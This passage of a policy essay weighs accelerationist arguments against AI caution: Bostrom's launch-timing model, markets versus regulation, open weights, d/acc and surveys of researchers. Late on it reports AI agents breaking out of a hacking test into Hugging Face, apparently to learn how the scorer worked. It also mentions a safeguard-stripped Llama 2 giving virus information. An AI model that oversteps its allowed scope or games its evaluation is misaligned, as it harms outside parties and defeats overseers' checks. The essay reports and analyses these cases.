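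A small example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much. AI raises consumption by 8 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. When the planner switches it off, consumption stays where it is. Write *c* for consumption, *u(c)* for the well-being it gives in a year, and *u′(c)* for the well-being from one extra unit. Another year of AI adds about 0.08 × *c* × *u′(c)* and puts 1 per cent of *u(c)* at risk. The planner should stop when these are equal, which is when

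*u(c)* ÷ (*c* × *u′(c)*) = 8.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If it starts at 5 and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), the value of life rises slowly and the planner runs the AI for about 37 years. By then people are 20 times richer, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 31 per cent. With the same starting value but gains that fade faster, so that well-being is a constant minus 1/*c*, people who are already comfortable gain less from more money but lose just as much by dying. The planner then stops after five years, when people are 50 per cent richer and the accumulated risk is 5 per cent.

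Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones assumes that AI also reduces mortality. People are then risking years of life to gain more of them, so it matters less how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, for instance, a person who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death.

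Greater wealth is a rather poor reason to risk extinction, unless people value extra wealth nearly as much once they are already rich. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mostly on potential medical advances. This is a problem for Andreessen, who calls growth the source of everything good.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom argues in his paper that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison some people make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. The paper surprised readers who knew him as a leading voice on existential risk.

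He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

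(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. With a gain of only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research brings the risk down. The table gives some of the best waiting times he calculates. The figures in brackets are for a person who discounts future years by 3 per cent annually.

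| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now (launch now) | launch now (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

The reductions in risk are proportional, so a 10 per cent reduction lowers a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent. Waits are short when safety work progresses very quickly, because it is soon finished, and often also short when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

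The undiscounted figures come from a rule like the break-even sum. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it removes more risk than the year's deaths cost. In Bostrom's model, that makes it right to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*k* + *m*₀),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *k* is the speed at which safety work shrinks the risk. With a 10 per cent yearly fall, *k* is 0.105 and the answer is 18.6 per cent. So the person who waits eight months then launches with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody.

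Much of that haste comes from a simplification. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate about 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the real number. Most deaths come late in life, so in the near term far fewer people would die during a delay than his model implies. Putting the actual rate of 0.73 per cent into the same formula lowers the risk at launch to about 6 per cent and lengthens the wait from eight months to more than eleven years. That wait is a little too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the true figure would still be closer to a decade than to eight months.

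Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers, and he reaches a different practical conclusion from Andreessen. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system. In a fuller model, he assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after that point, then at 25 per cent for a year, then slowly. He finds that the best plan is often to hurry towards the capability and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A founder who cites him in favour of haste should therefore accept the pause as well. He also models safety tests, and notes that their value depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

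### Who gets a say

In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. He also expected people to quote the paper as vague support for acceleration. A summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445* seems to bear this out. Clark headed it with the words "so we should go for it", although he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

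Another commenter, habryka, compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who will kill anyone in his way. The comparison is unfair, because the view gives weight to everyone alive. But he was right that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Bostrom answered that he was working out one component of a possible moral view and did not endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia.

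One reader recoded the model to suppose that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that fell by 10 per cent a year, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and the people making the sacrifice could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Even a little concern for descendants can therefore justify a much longer delay in this model.

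Häggström's main complaint is about consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have an operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and he is shocked that Bostrom never raises the issue. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of death in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would question the sanity of whoever asked. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that one can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does little to justify a founder acting on the paper without asking anyone.

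### How much safety a delay buys

Accelerationists can best answer by accepting that future people matter but denying that delay would protect them. If nobody can make an AI safer before it exists, waiting removes no risk, and the deaths during the delay achieve nothing. Other dangers also continue during a delay. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching against the steady risk of some other catastrophe. The best time to launch is when the gain from another year of safety work no longer exceeds the loss from that background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more risk.

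Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause can itself do harm, including work moving to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities leap when it ends. These are real possibilities, though several apply mainly to a badly designed pause and much less to a careful one. None of them shows that delay is useless on average. Both sides are guessing how much risk a year of safety work removes, the most important number in the dispute, because nobody has measured it.

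If progress does leap after a pause, though, it recovers some of the lost time, and the pause causes fewer deaths than the break-even calculation assumes. Other bottlenecks have a similar effect, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, which takes years however clever the AI that designed them. Andreessen himself, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), thinks that both utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change, because a world of eight billion people is messy. If trials and hospitals set the pace, losing a year of laboratory research may delay treatments by much less than a year, though later progress can't make up for any delay to people who die in the meantime.

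The calculation also changes for a single company. Delaying all of AI medicine by three months would, on the most generous assumptions, lead to 15 million deaths, and would have to cut the risk by 0.18 percentage points to break even. But a developer that spends three more months testing its own model does not delay the whole field by three months, because its rivals carry on. Bostrom estimates that the leader is a few months ahead. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The safety gain is smaller too, since the competitor's model may be the dangerous one. Even so, the charge of murder fits a permanent worldwide ban much better than it fits a company's decision to test for a few more months.

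## The argument that markets and openness are safer than control

An accelerationist can admit that AI is dangerous and still oppose restraint if he thinks the people imposing it would make the danger worse. Accelerationists usually defend this view with four claims: competition among many AIs keeps each of them in check, regulators know too little to steer anything so complicated, safety rules protect big companies and concentrate power, and a country that slows down gives China the lead. A person can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. Someone worried mainly about China, for instance, might want a good deal of state control.

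### Competition among many AIs

Guillaume Verdon thinks the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities". He argued on Manifold in mid-2026 that a company or country far ahead of the rest could predict what everyone else would do and dominate them, while holders of roughly equal AIs would have little to gain from a fight. He also argued that decentralised systems tolerate faults better, because healthy cells can outgrow a bad one, whereas anyone who corrupts the top node of a centralised system controls all of it. He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a good person, but worried that less honest people could take the company from him.

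Accelerationists also rely on customers, who can drop a model that misbehaves. This works for some harms. If a coding agent wipes a customer's database, the customer leaves and tells other people. But the customer has to suffer the damage, notice it and trace it to the model.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $200 million by skipping a three-month test. Skipping it adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost $50 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion and other people would bear the rest. The developer's expected loss is $50 million, so it skips the test. On average, it gains $150 million and everyone else loses $450 million. Competition makes this worse, because much of the $200 million comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. If the rival skips its test too, most of the gain disappears for both companies, and the public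 faces the added risk from both.

If the law made the developer pay for the whole accident, the developer would reverse its decision, provided it had $50 billion. But no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everybody.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the incentives behind AI development, "competition, profit, speed", are misaligned with safety. It accuses effective accelerationists of wanting an eighteenth-century economic system to manage twenty-first-century technology, and it proposes treating AI as a commons and favouring tools over autonomous agents. The eighteenth-century comparison is unfair to modern markets, which have courts, insurers and product standards. But it is a fair criticism of Verdon, who expects the market to supply caution and says little about how much of that caution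 comes from the rules around it. He also complains that Anthropic is building a dominant AI "even though that's not what the market wants", which is hard to reconcile with his trust in the market to prevent such dominance.

Rival AIs may not stay in balance either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose each AI improves at a rate proportional to the square of its ability, because more capable AIs are better at improving AIs. If the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, the leader will be at 2.4 when the follower reaches 2, and at 110 when the follower reaches 10.

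Nobody knows whether progress will look like this, and rivals who copy the leader's discoveries would narrow the gap. Verdon's enthusiasm for open source makes sense as a way to sustain that copying. Buterin's experience with Ethereum made him doubt that a balance would maintain itself. Ethereum's developers had worked to keep any one program from running most of the network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70 per cent to under 45. In his 2023 essay, he credited this to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than an automatic market process.

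### What regulators can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. He said that prices carry this knowledge between them, and that no planner could collect it all. Marc Andreessen cites Hayek in his manifesto, but Beff Jezos and bayeslord go further. They argue that officials use crude models of what a rule will do, and that information decays on its way up a hierarchy. In their view, even officials who could watch everything through a "CCP-style panopticon" would fail, because they would have to reduce a chaotic system to terms a human can understand.

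This is a good argument against officials who want to decide which AI products people need, but it is much weaker against rules that take little knowledge to write. A government can ban the dumping of solvent in a river without understanding the whole economy, and it can require a developer to report a break-in or to check whether an AI model helps people make pathogens. Prices also don't reflect a harm that nobody has to pay for.

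If nobody can predict a chaotic system, a company can't know that its release is harmless, which is a reason to prefer steps it can undo. Regulators lack information partly because the companies have the test results, so a disclosure rule would help.

Hsu, who is friendly to e/acc, objected on its opponents' behalf that they would accept as much variety as they could get, so long as the chance of a terrible outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive innovation comes from rare events that nobody foresees. His example was San Francisco's startup scene, where investors tolerate many failures for a few enormous successes.

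The example weakens his argument. Backing 100 different startups appeals to an investor because she can lose only the money she put into each one. If one bad startup could wipe out the other 99, she would inspect every company carefully before letting it open. A fair reply is that regulators can't always tell which experiments are dangerous and will block some good ones, which is a reason to keep rules narrow.

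### Rules that favour big companies

A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes half the revenue of a startup with sales of $10 million, but only 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. The big company might therefore welcome the rule. In June 2023 Andreessen made this argument by comparing AI regulation to Prohibition in the United States. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In his telling, sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are AI executives who want the government to protect them from startups and open source.

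Verdon fears that safety will become the excuse for merging the leading laboratories with the state, which he considers worse than a cartel. He told Hsu that a government could then use its AI to "engineer consent for anything", and democracy would be an illusion. He thinks concentrated power attracts people who want to abuse it, however decent the founders were. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's clash with the Trump administration, in which he says the company lost control of its own model. He said this would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had comparable models.

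He may well be right that a government can more easily pressure a sole supplier. But he says he is aligned with the administration that pressured Anthropic, and he praises its AI policy as deregulatory. The pressure therefore did not come from a government of doomers, and getting rid of safety rules would not have removed it.

Capture also depends on how legislators write a rule. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so small startups are exempt from them. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, points to hardware as a reason that so few companies build frontier models, and hardware is a bigger obstacle than rules. Only a handful of companies make the chips, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of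 them. A startup would still need those chips if every safety law were repealed. The capture argument is a good reason to ask who drafted a rule and who is exempt, but accelerationists too often treat it as a reason to have no rule.

### The race with China

Andreessen wrote in the same June 2023 essay that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance in it and the West does not. He proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." The argument is that if one country holds back, its rival will build the dangerous systems anyway and gain the economic and military strength that AI brings. Hsu described a more general case to Verdon, in which one region slows down while the other is "accelerating like crazy", and Verdon said that those who slow down "just get faded out".

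How much this matters depends on the size of the lead and how long the rule delays the leader. A three-month test uses up half of a six-month lead, while a requirement to publish test results may add only a few days. The argument also assumes that the rival will not slow down too. It fails when the rival gets its progress from the leader, since a company that skimps on security to move faster may have its model stolen. It also fails if the danger is an AI that nobody can control, because building one first would bring no benefit.

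The China argument is hard to reconcile with support for openness, because an American company that publishes its weights immediately makes them available to Chinese laboratories. Accelerationists can answer that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek already publish strong open models, and that the rest of the world will build on those if it has no American alternative. That is a reasonable argument about preserving American influence, but it does not explain how openness would preserve a military lead.

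Hsu and Verdon also argued that slowing AI would require a world government, because otherwise a country such as Singapore could keep building. Verdon thought the authorities would have to control "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement. That might be true of a permanent ban on all advanced AI. But a frontier training run needs a building full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could check the large sites without searching basements. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles without a shared government. As algorithms improve, smaller sites will be able to do more, so an agreement of this kind would probably slow AI for years rather than decades.

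### Weights nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights spreads power more directly than anything else a developer can do. Outside researchers can examine the model, and users don't have to trust the company or fear that it will cut them off. Verdon calls open source "not perfect" but a good way to spread AI power.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, though. Anyone with modest hardware can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and other people can copy the altered version indefinitely. If the model stays closed, the developer can fix faults, watch for misuse and close accounts.

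Opponents of open release have predicted some disasters that had not happened by 2026. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues asked hackathon participants to seek help from Meta's open model Llama 2 in obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version mostly refused, but a version with its safeguards removed gave some of them nearly all the key information. The researchers did not compare these participants with a group using only a search engine, so they could not tell how much the model added. Nobody has publicly traced a pandemic or any other mass-casualty attack to an open model.

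Accelerationists deserve some credit for this, but three years without an attack can't settle much about rare events. If such attacks came at random, once a year on average, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three years. If they came once a decade, the chance would be 74 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of several attacks a year, but very little evidence against a rate of one a decade. It also covers only the models released so far, and a more capable one could be different.

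Lesser harms did appear. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding almost 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum. Offenders could make such images with open models on their own computers, where no company would notice. The victims were not customers, so a company's fear of losing business would not have protected them.

Closed models can also be misused. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, a closed model, to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded. But Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts, which would have been impossible if the attackers had been running a copy on their own machines. The case suggests that capable agents need monitoring, which open weights make much harder.

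A cautious developer could keep a new model closed for a few months, give defenders access first, and publish the weights if nothing went wrong. It would lose some of the benefits of openness during that time, but a developer that publishes immediately gives up the option of waiting.

### Buterin's alternative

Buterin tried to keep the accelerationists' suspicion of central power without their indifference to which technologies are accelerated. He published his essay in November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) quoted his complaint that OpenAI's structure had put power in "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people". His proposal, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and technologies that spread power instead of concentrating it. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

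The idea comes partly from political geography. Mountains protect the Swiss and the peoples of Zomia (the highlands of South-East Asia), and Buterin thinks places that are easy to defend can more easily stay free. He wants technology to provide similar protection. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists four kinds of defence: sturdy infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellite network; protection against disease, such as better vaccines; defences against hacking; and defences against false information.

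Buterin published a sequel in January 2025. Its Chinese translation, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), reports progress on open-source vaccines, indoor air quality and Community Notes, the system that lets X users add corrections to posts. It also describes cryptographic proofs that let a person show, for example, that she holds a valid identity document without revealing its other details.

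In the sequel, Buterin went further on AI and favoured making users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would give the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so that nobody could use it to switch off a rival. He had rejected slowing AI down in 2024, so even as a fallback the switch is a large concession to the people who want one.

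Defence can be hard to tell from attack, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Verdon told Hsu that developers who dwell on cyberweapons and bioweapons bring them about, and that Anthropic would have had less trouble if it had simply built an intelligent model. That seems optimistic, because a model that understands code very well can probably find flaws whether or not its makers were thinking about them. Defensive acceleration also needs time, since a new vaccine has to reach billions of people and hospitals have to install each software repair, while an attacker needs only one unprotected target. It needs public money too, because clean air in a public building benefits everyone who enters, so a market will tend to supply too little of it.

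### The debate of March 2026

Buterin and Verdon argued about that need for time on a podcast that first aired on 25 March 2026. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), they discussed open source, open hardware, surveillance and whether anyone can steer acceleration. The setting was friendlier to Verdon, since Eddy Lazzarin, the a16z crypto technology chief who joined them, also appears in the a16z episode "The Case Against an AI Pause".

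Both men want AI power spread widely, favor open source, and fear a future in which a single government or company controls the strongest AI. Neither wants to stop AI permanently. They disagree about whether developing AI faster will spread power widely.

Coinlive reports that Buterin called an eight-year path to artificial general intelligence safer than a four-year one. He thought a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but he doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path. He also said that more computing power can't speed up the work of taking people's individual circumstances into account. He called it "extremely imbalanced acceleration" when some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless. On the most generous assumptions about the lives AI could save, a four-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about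 2.9 percentage points to break even. Buterin's preference is reasonable if four more years of defensive work would reduce the risk that much, but nobody has shown that it would.

According to the article reposted by MEXC, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it, and that slowing down lets less scrupulous people pull ahead. The article mixes reporting with commentary, so it is a loose guide to his words, but he made much the same argument to Hsu a few months later. He said that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress" and that he was at peace with every path the future might take. He urged people who want good outcomes to contribute to open source and join laboratories that compete with the leaders. If AI ability does widen every small lead, this advice depends on rivals copying quickly enough to keep up. Buterin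 would fund defences and prepare a way to slow down, but his plan depends on governments agreeing to build such a mechanism and then not abusing it.

Verdon leaves room for policy later. In an earlier debate with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, he accepted that people should improve institutions but said "right now it's far too early". When Leahy asked when the right time would be, Verdon said only that it had not come. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a post on LessWrong, sides with Verdon but is more specific about when to act. The post says that if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on, people would probably need to slow down and work out why.

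Something similar has since happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The evaluation organisation METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Verdon told Hsu that people wrongly imagine machines as greedy and self-interested, and that current models have little interest in their own survival. He may be right, but the break-in required neither greed nor a wish to survive. The case doesn't match the Minecraft example exactly, because these agents were instructed to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, but it is close enough that people who think it is too early for added restraint should be able to say what event would change their minds.

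## How common the belief is, and why a few holders could matter

Few founders accept every argument described so far. Most of those who reject caution rely mainly on one, and which one can affect the precautions they take. A founder who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to test for danger, but one who fears a monopoly on AI might test a model carefully and then publish its weights.

### Four reasons for rejecting caution

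Arthur Mensch, co-founder and chief executive of the French developer Mistral, doubts that runaway AI is a real danger. In April 2024 he told The New York Times that the rhetoric around artificial general intelligence was "about creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. In June 2025 he told The Times of London that he worried more about people losing skills by relying too heavily on AI. Someone with these views could still support ordinary product testing, so they don't show how Mistral tests its releases.

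George Hotz, who became known as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and now runs the AI hardware company tiny corp, thinks openness is safer. In August 2023 he debated Connor Leahy and then Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Without claiming that AI was harmless, Hotz argued that a small group in sole control of it would be worse, and that many competing AIs were unlikely to unite against people.

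The founders of Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, argue that restraint is futile. They started the company in 2025 with the aim of automating all work, and it builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. In an October 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*, they pointed out that isolated civilisations developed farming and writing separately, and that rival inventors have often invented the same device at nearly the same time. They concluded that people can choose only whether to speed up full automation or leave it to others.

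Their history is good evidence that a technology rarely depends on one inventor, but we can learn much less from it about timing. If every leading developer took three years longer, the technology would still arrive, but safety researchers would have three more years to work.

Guillaume Verdon accepts that machines might succeed humanity, though he tolerates this more than he campaigns for it. In 2022 he professed no allegiance to biological life, and in 2026 he said he was at peace with every path the future might take. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has been blunter, predicting that "humans will not remain the crown of creation". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes his prediction and lists accelerationism among the reasons someone might deliberately release a dangerous AI.

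The four reasons overlap. Mechanize's founders have also attacked the case for expecting doom, and Hotz's trust in competition is close to Verdon's. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) warn in *Views on AI aren't binary* against sorting people into two camps, because people disagree separately about how much control anyone has over the technology's course, whether open models are dangerous and whether AI companies hold too much power. A founder can be accelerationist on one of these questions and cautious on another.

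Statements also go out of date. Of the four positions, only Verdon's is based on statements from 2026, and some people changed their minds that year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Anyone who had classed him as a proponent of acceleration in June would have needed to reconsider in August.

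### Fourteen texts by seven executives

Nobody seems to have counted the founders who reject caution. The closest thing to a measurement is *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a study of what powerful people in AI have written. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 executives and investors who have a large say in how companies fund and build AI. He kept the seven who had written most about AI's social effects and chose two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. The seven were Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Marc Andreessen, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI.

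He looked for what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He labelled individual sentences as supporting or contradicting it, and also labelled how each author responded to concerns about AI. Central or forceful claims, such as a promise of utopia or the dismissal of a concern, count double. After adjusting for length, he had two totals per 1,000 words, *P* for the doctrine and *A* against it, and combined them into two scores:

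adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = the smaller of *P* and *A* ÷ (*P* + *A*)

In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, worth two points each, and four that put efficiency first, worth one point each. That makes 16 points, or 8 per 1,000 words. If the author's responses to concerns add 2, *P* is 10. If *A* is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is entirely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

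Andreessen's June 2023 essay and his manifesto both combine high adherence with low balance. The manifesto contains more dismissals of concerns than any of the other 13 texts and is the only one that acknowledges no concerns. These authors most often earned points against the doctrine by acknowledging a risk, so an author who acknowledges none will look extreme on both scores.

The rest of the group varies much more. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy are about as one-sided in the opposite direction. Khosla in 2017 and Pichai in 2020 leaned slightly against the doctrine, and Taneja's 2022 chapter is almost evenly balanced. Five of the seven authors adhered more closely to the doctrine in their later text than in their earlier one, and only Suleyman's adherence fell after the launch of ChatGPT. Pérez-Urbina cautions that two texts by one person may differ because they had different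 audiences, so a change in score may not reflect a change of mind.

His scores measure enthusiasm for technology better than they measure hostility to caution. A proposed technical fix for a danger counts double in favour of the doctrine, so an engineer who suggested a better way to detect deceptive AI would score as a believer. A rebuttal also counts in favour, correct or not. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* is among the highest scorers, alongside the manifesto, though he had signed the statement on extinction risk the year before.

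Pérez-Urbina also notes that 18 of the 19 did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the emphasis on safety. That inference is weak, because Amodei was one of the 18 and three years later he signed a letter asking for a way to slow AI down.

### Surveys of researchers and founders

Surveys can reach people who never publish a manifesto. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry about losing a race to China.

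About 16 per cent of the researchers wanted "much faster" progress and 23 per cent "somewhat faster". Another 27 per cent preferred the current speed, 30 per cent wanted somewhat slower progress, and 5 per cent much slower. Slightly more therefore wanted to speed up (39 per cent) than to slow down (35 per cent). But most respondents also wanted research on reducing AI's risks to get more priority, so many of those who favoured speed can't have thought such research harmful. The share who reject caution the way e/acc does is probably well below 39 per cent.

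AI Impacts has since released a newer edition of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which it ran in 2024 and subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle suggests that the field is still worried, though a researcher can think AI is unsafe and still want it soon.

Researchers disagree even more about the size of the danger. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. On the most generous assumptions about what AI could cure, a researcher at the median would consider a year's delay worthwhile if it removed about a seventh of the risk, while one who answered 70 per cent would need it to remove only about a hundredth.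 Much of the disagreement about speed may come from these different estimates, without any difference in values.

The best survey of founders' politics dates from 2017, when the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein questioned more than 600 technology founders and executives in the United States. These entrepreneurs resembled Democrats on taxing the rich and paying for social programmes, but were much closer to Republicans on regulating business. Computer science students at Stanford showed a similar pattern before they had companies to protect, which suggests that the dislike of regulation isn't just self-interest.

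The survey included no questions about AI safety, and a founder can oppose government rules while paying for strict tests inside the company. But the survey helps explain how e/acc found an audience so quickly. Many of these founders already opposed regulation, and e/acc only had to apply that view to AI.

### The employees' letter

The largest public display of the opposite view came from employees of the leading AI developers. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, they published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier".

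The letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 on 2 August. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The signatories wanted the option to pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Like the founders of Mechanize, the signatories believe that competition stops any one company from holding back. Mechanize's founders conclude from this that restraint is pointless, while the signatories conclude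 that governments should make joint restraint possible.

Some signatories even have accelerationist sympathies. Vie McCoy of OpenAI addressed "my accelerationist followers", promised to fight a permanent pause, and said that for now "cool heads must prevail". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints her statement and others. It also includes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Trask of how many employees had signed by that first evening. The percentages are rough because he took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

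| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

A signing rate of 4 per cent is compatible with almost any level of agreement, because employees who did not sign may have disagreed or may have been away. The rate would be about 4 per cent if half of the staff agreed and one in twelve of those signed, or if one in twenty agreed and four-fifths of those signed.

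The signatories were self-selected, and their employers may have influenced who signed. At Anthropic, which supplied nearly half of the early signatures, an ambitious employee could see the chief executive's name on the list. At a company whose leader mocked the letter, the same employee might not have signed, or might have signed anonymously. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 267 anonymous entries. The blogger thezvi noticed that one large developer, SpaceX's xAI, was conspicuously missing. Its owner, Elon Musk, has changed his public position on AI risk more than once.

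A smaller study avoids some of these problems because the interviewers approached the participants. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but together with the letter it makes it unlikely that most senior researchers at frontier developers think the danger is imaginary.

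### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most people building frontier AI worry about it, the few who don't could matter, because each company decides for itself whether to train or release a model. The most optimistic company can go ahead whatever the others think.

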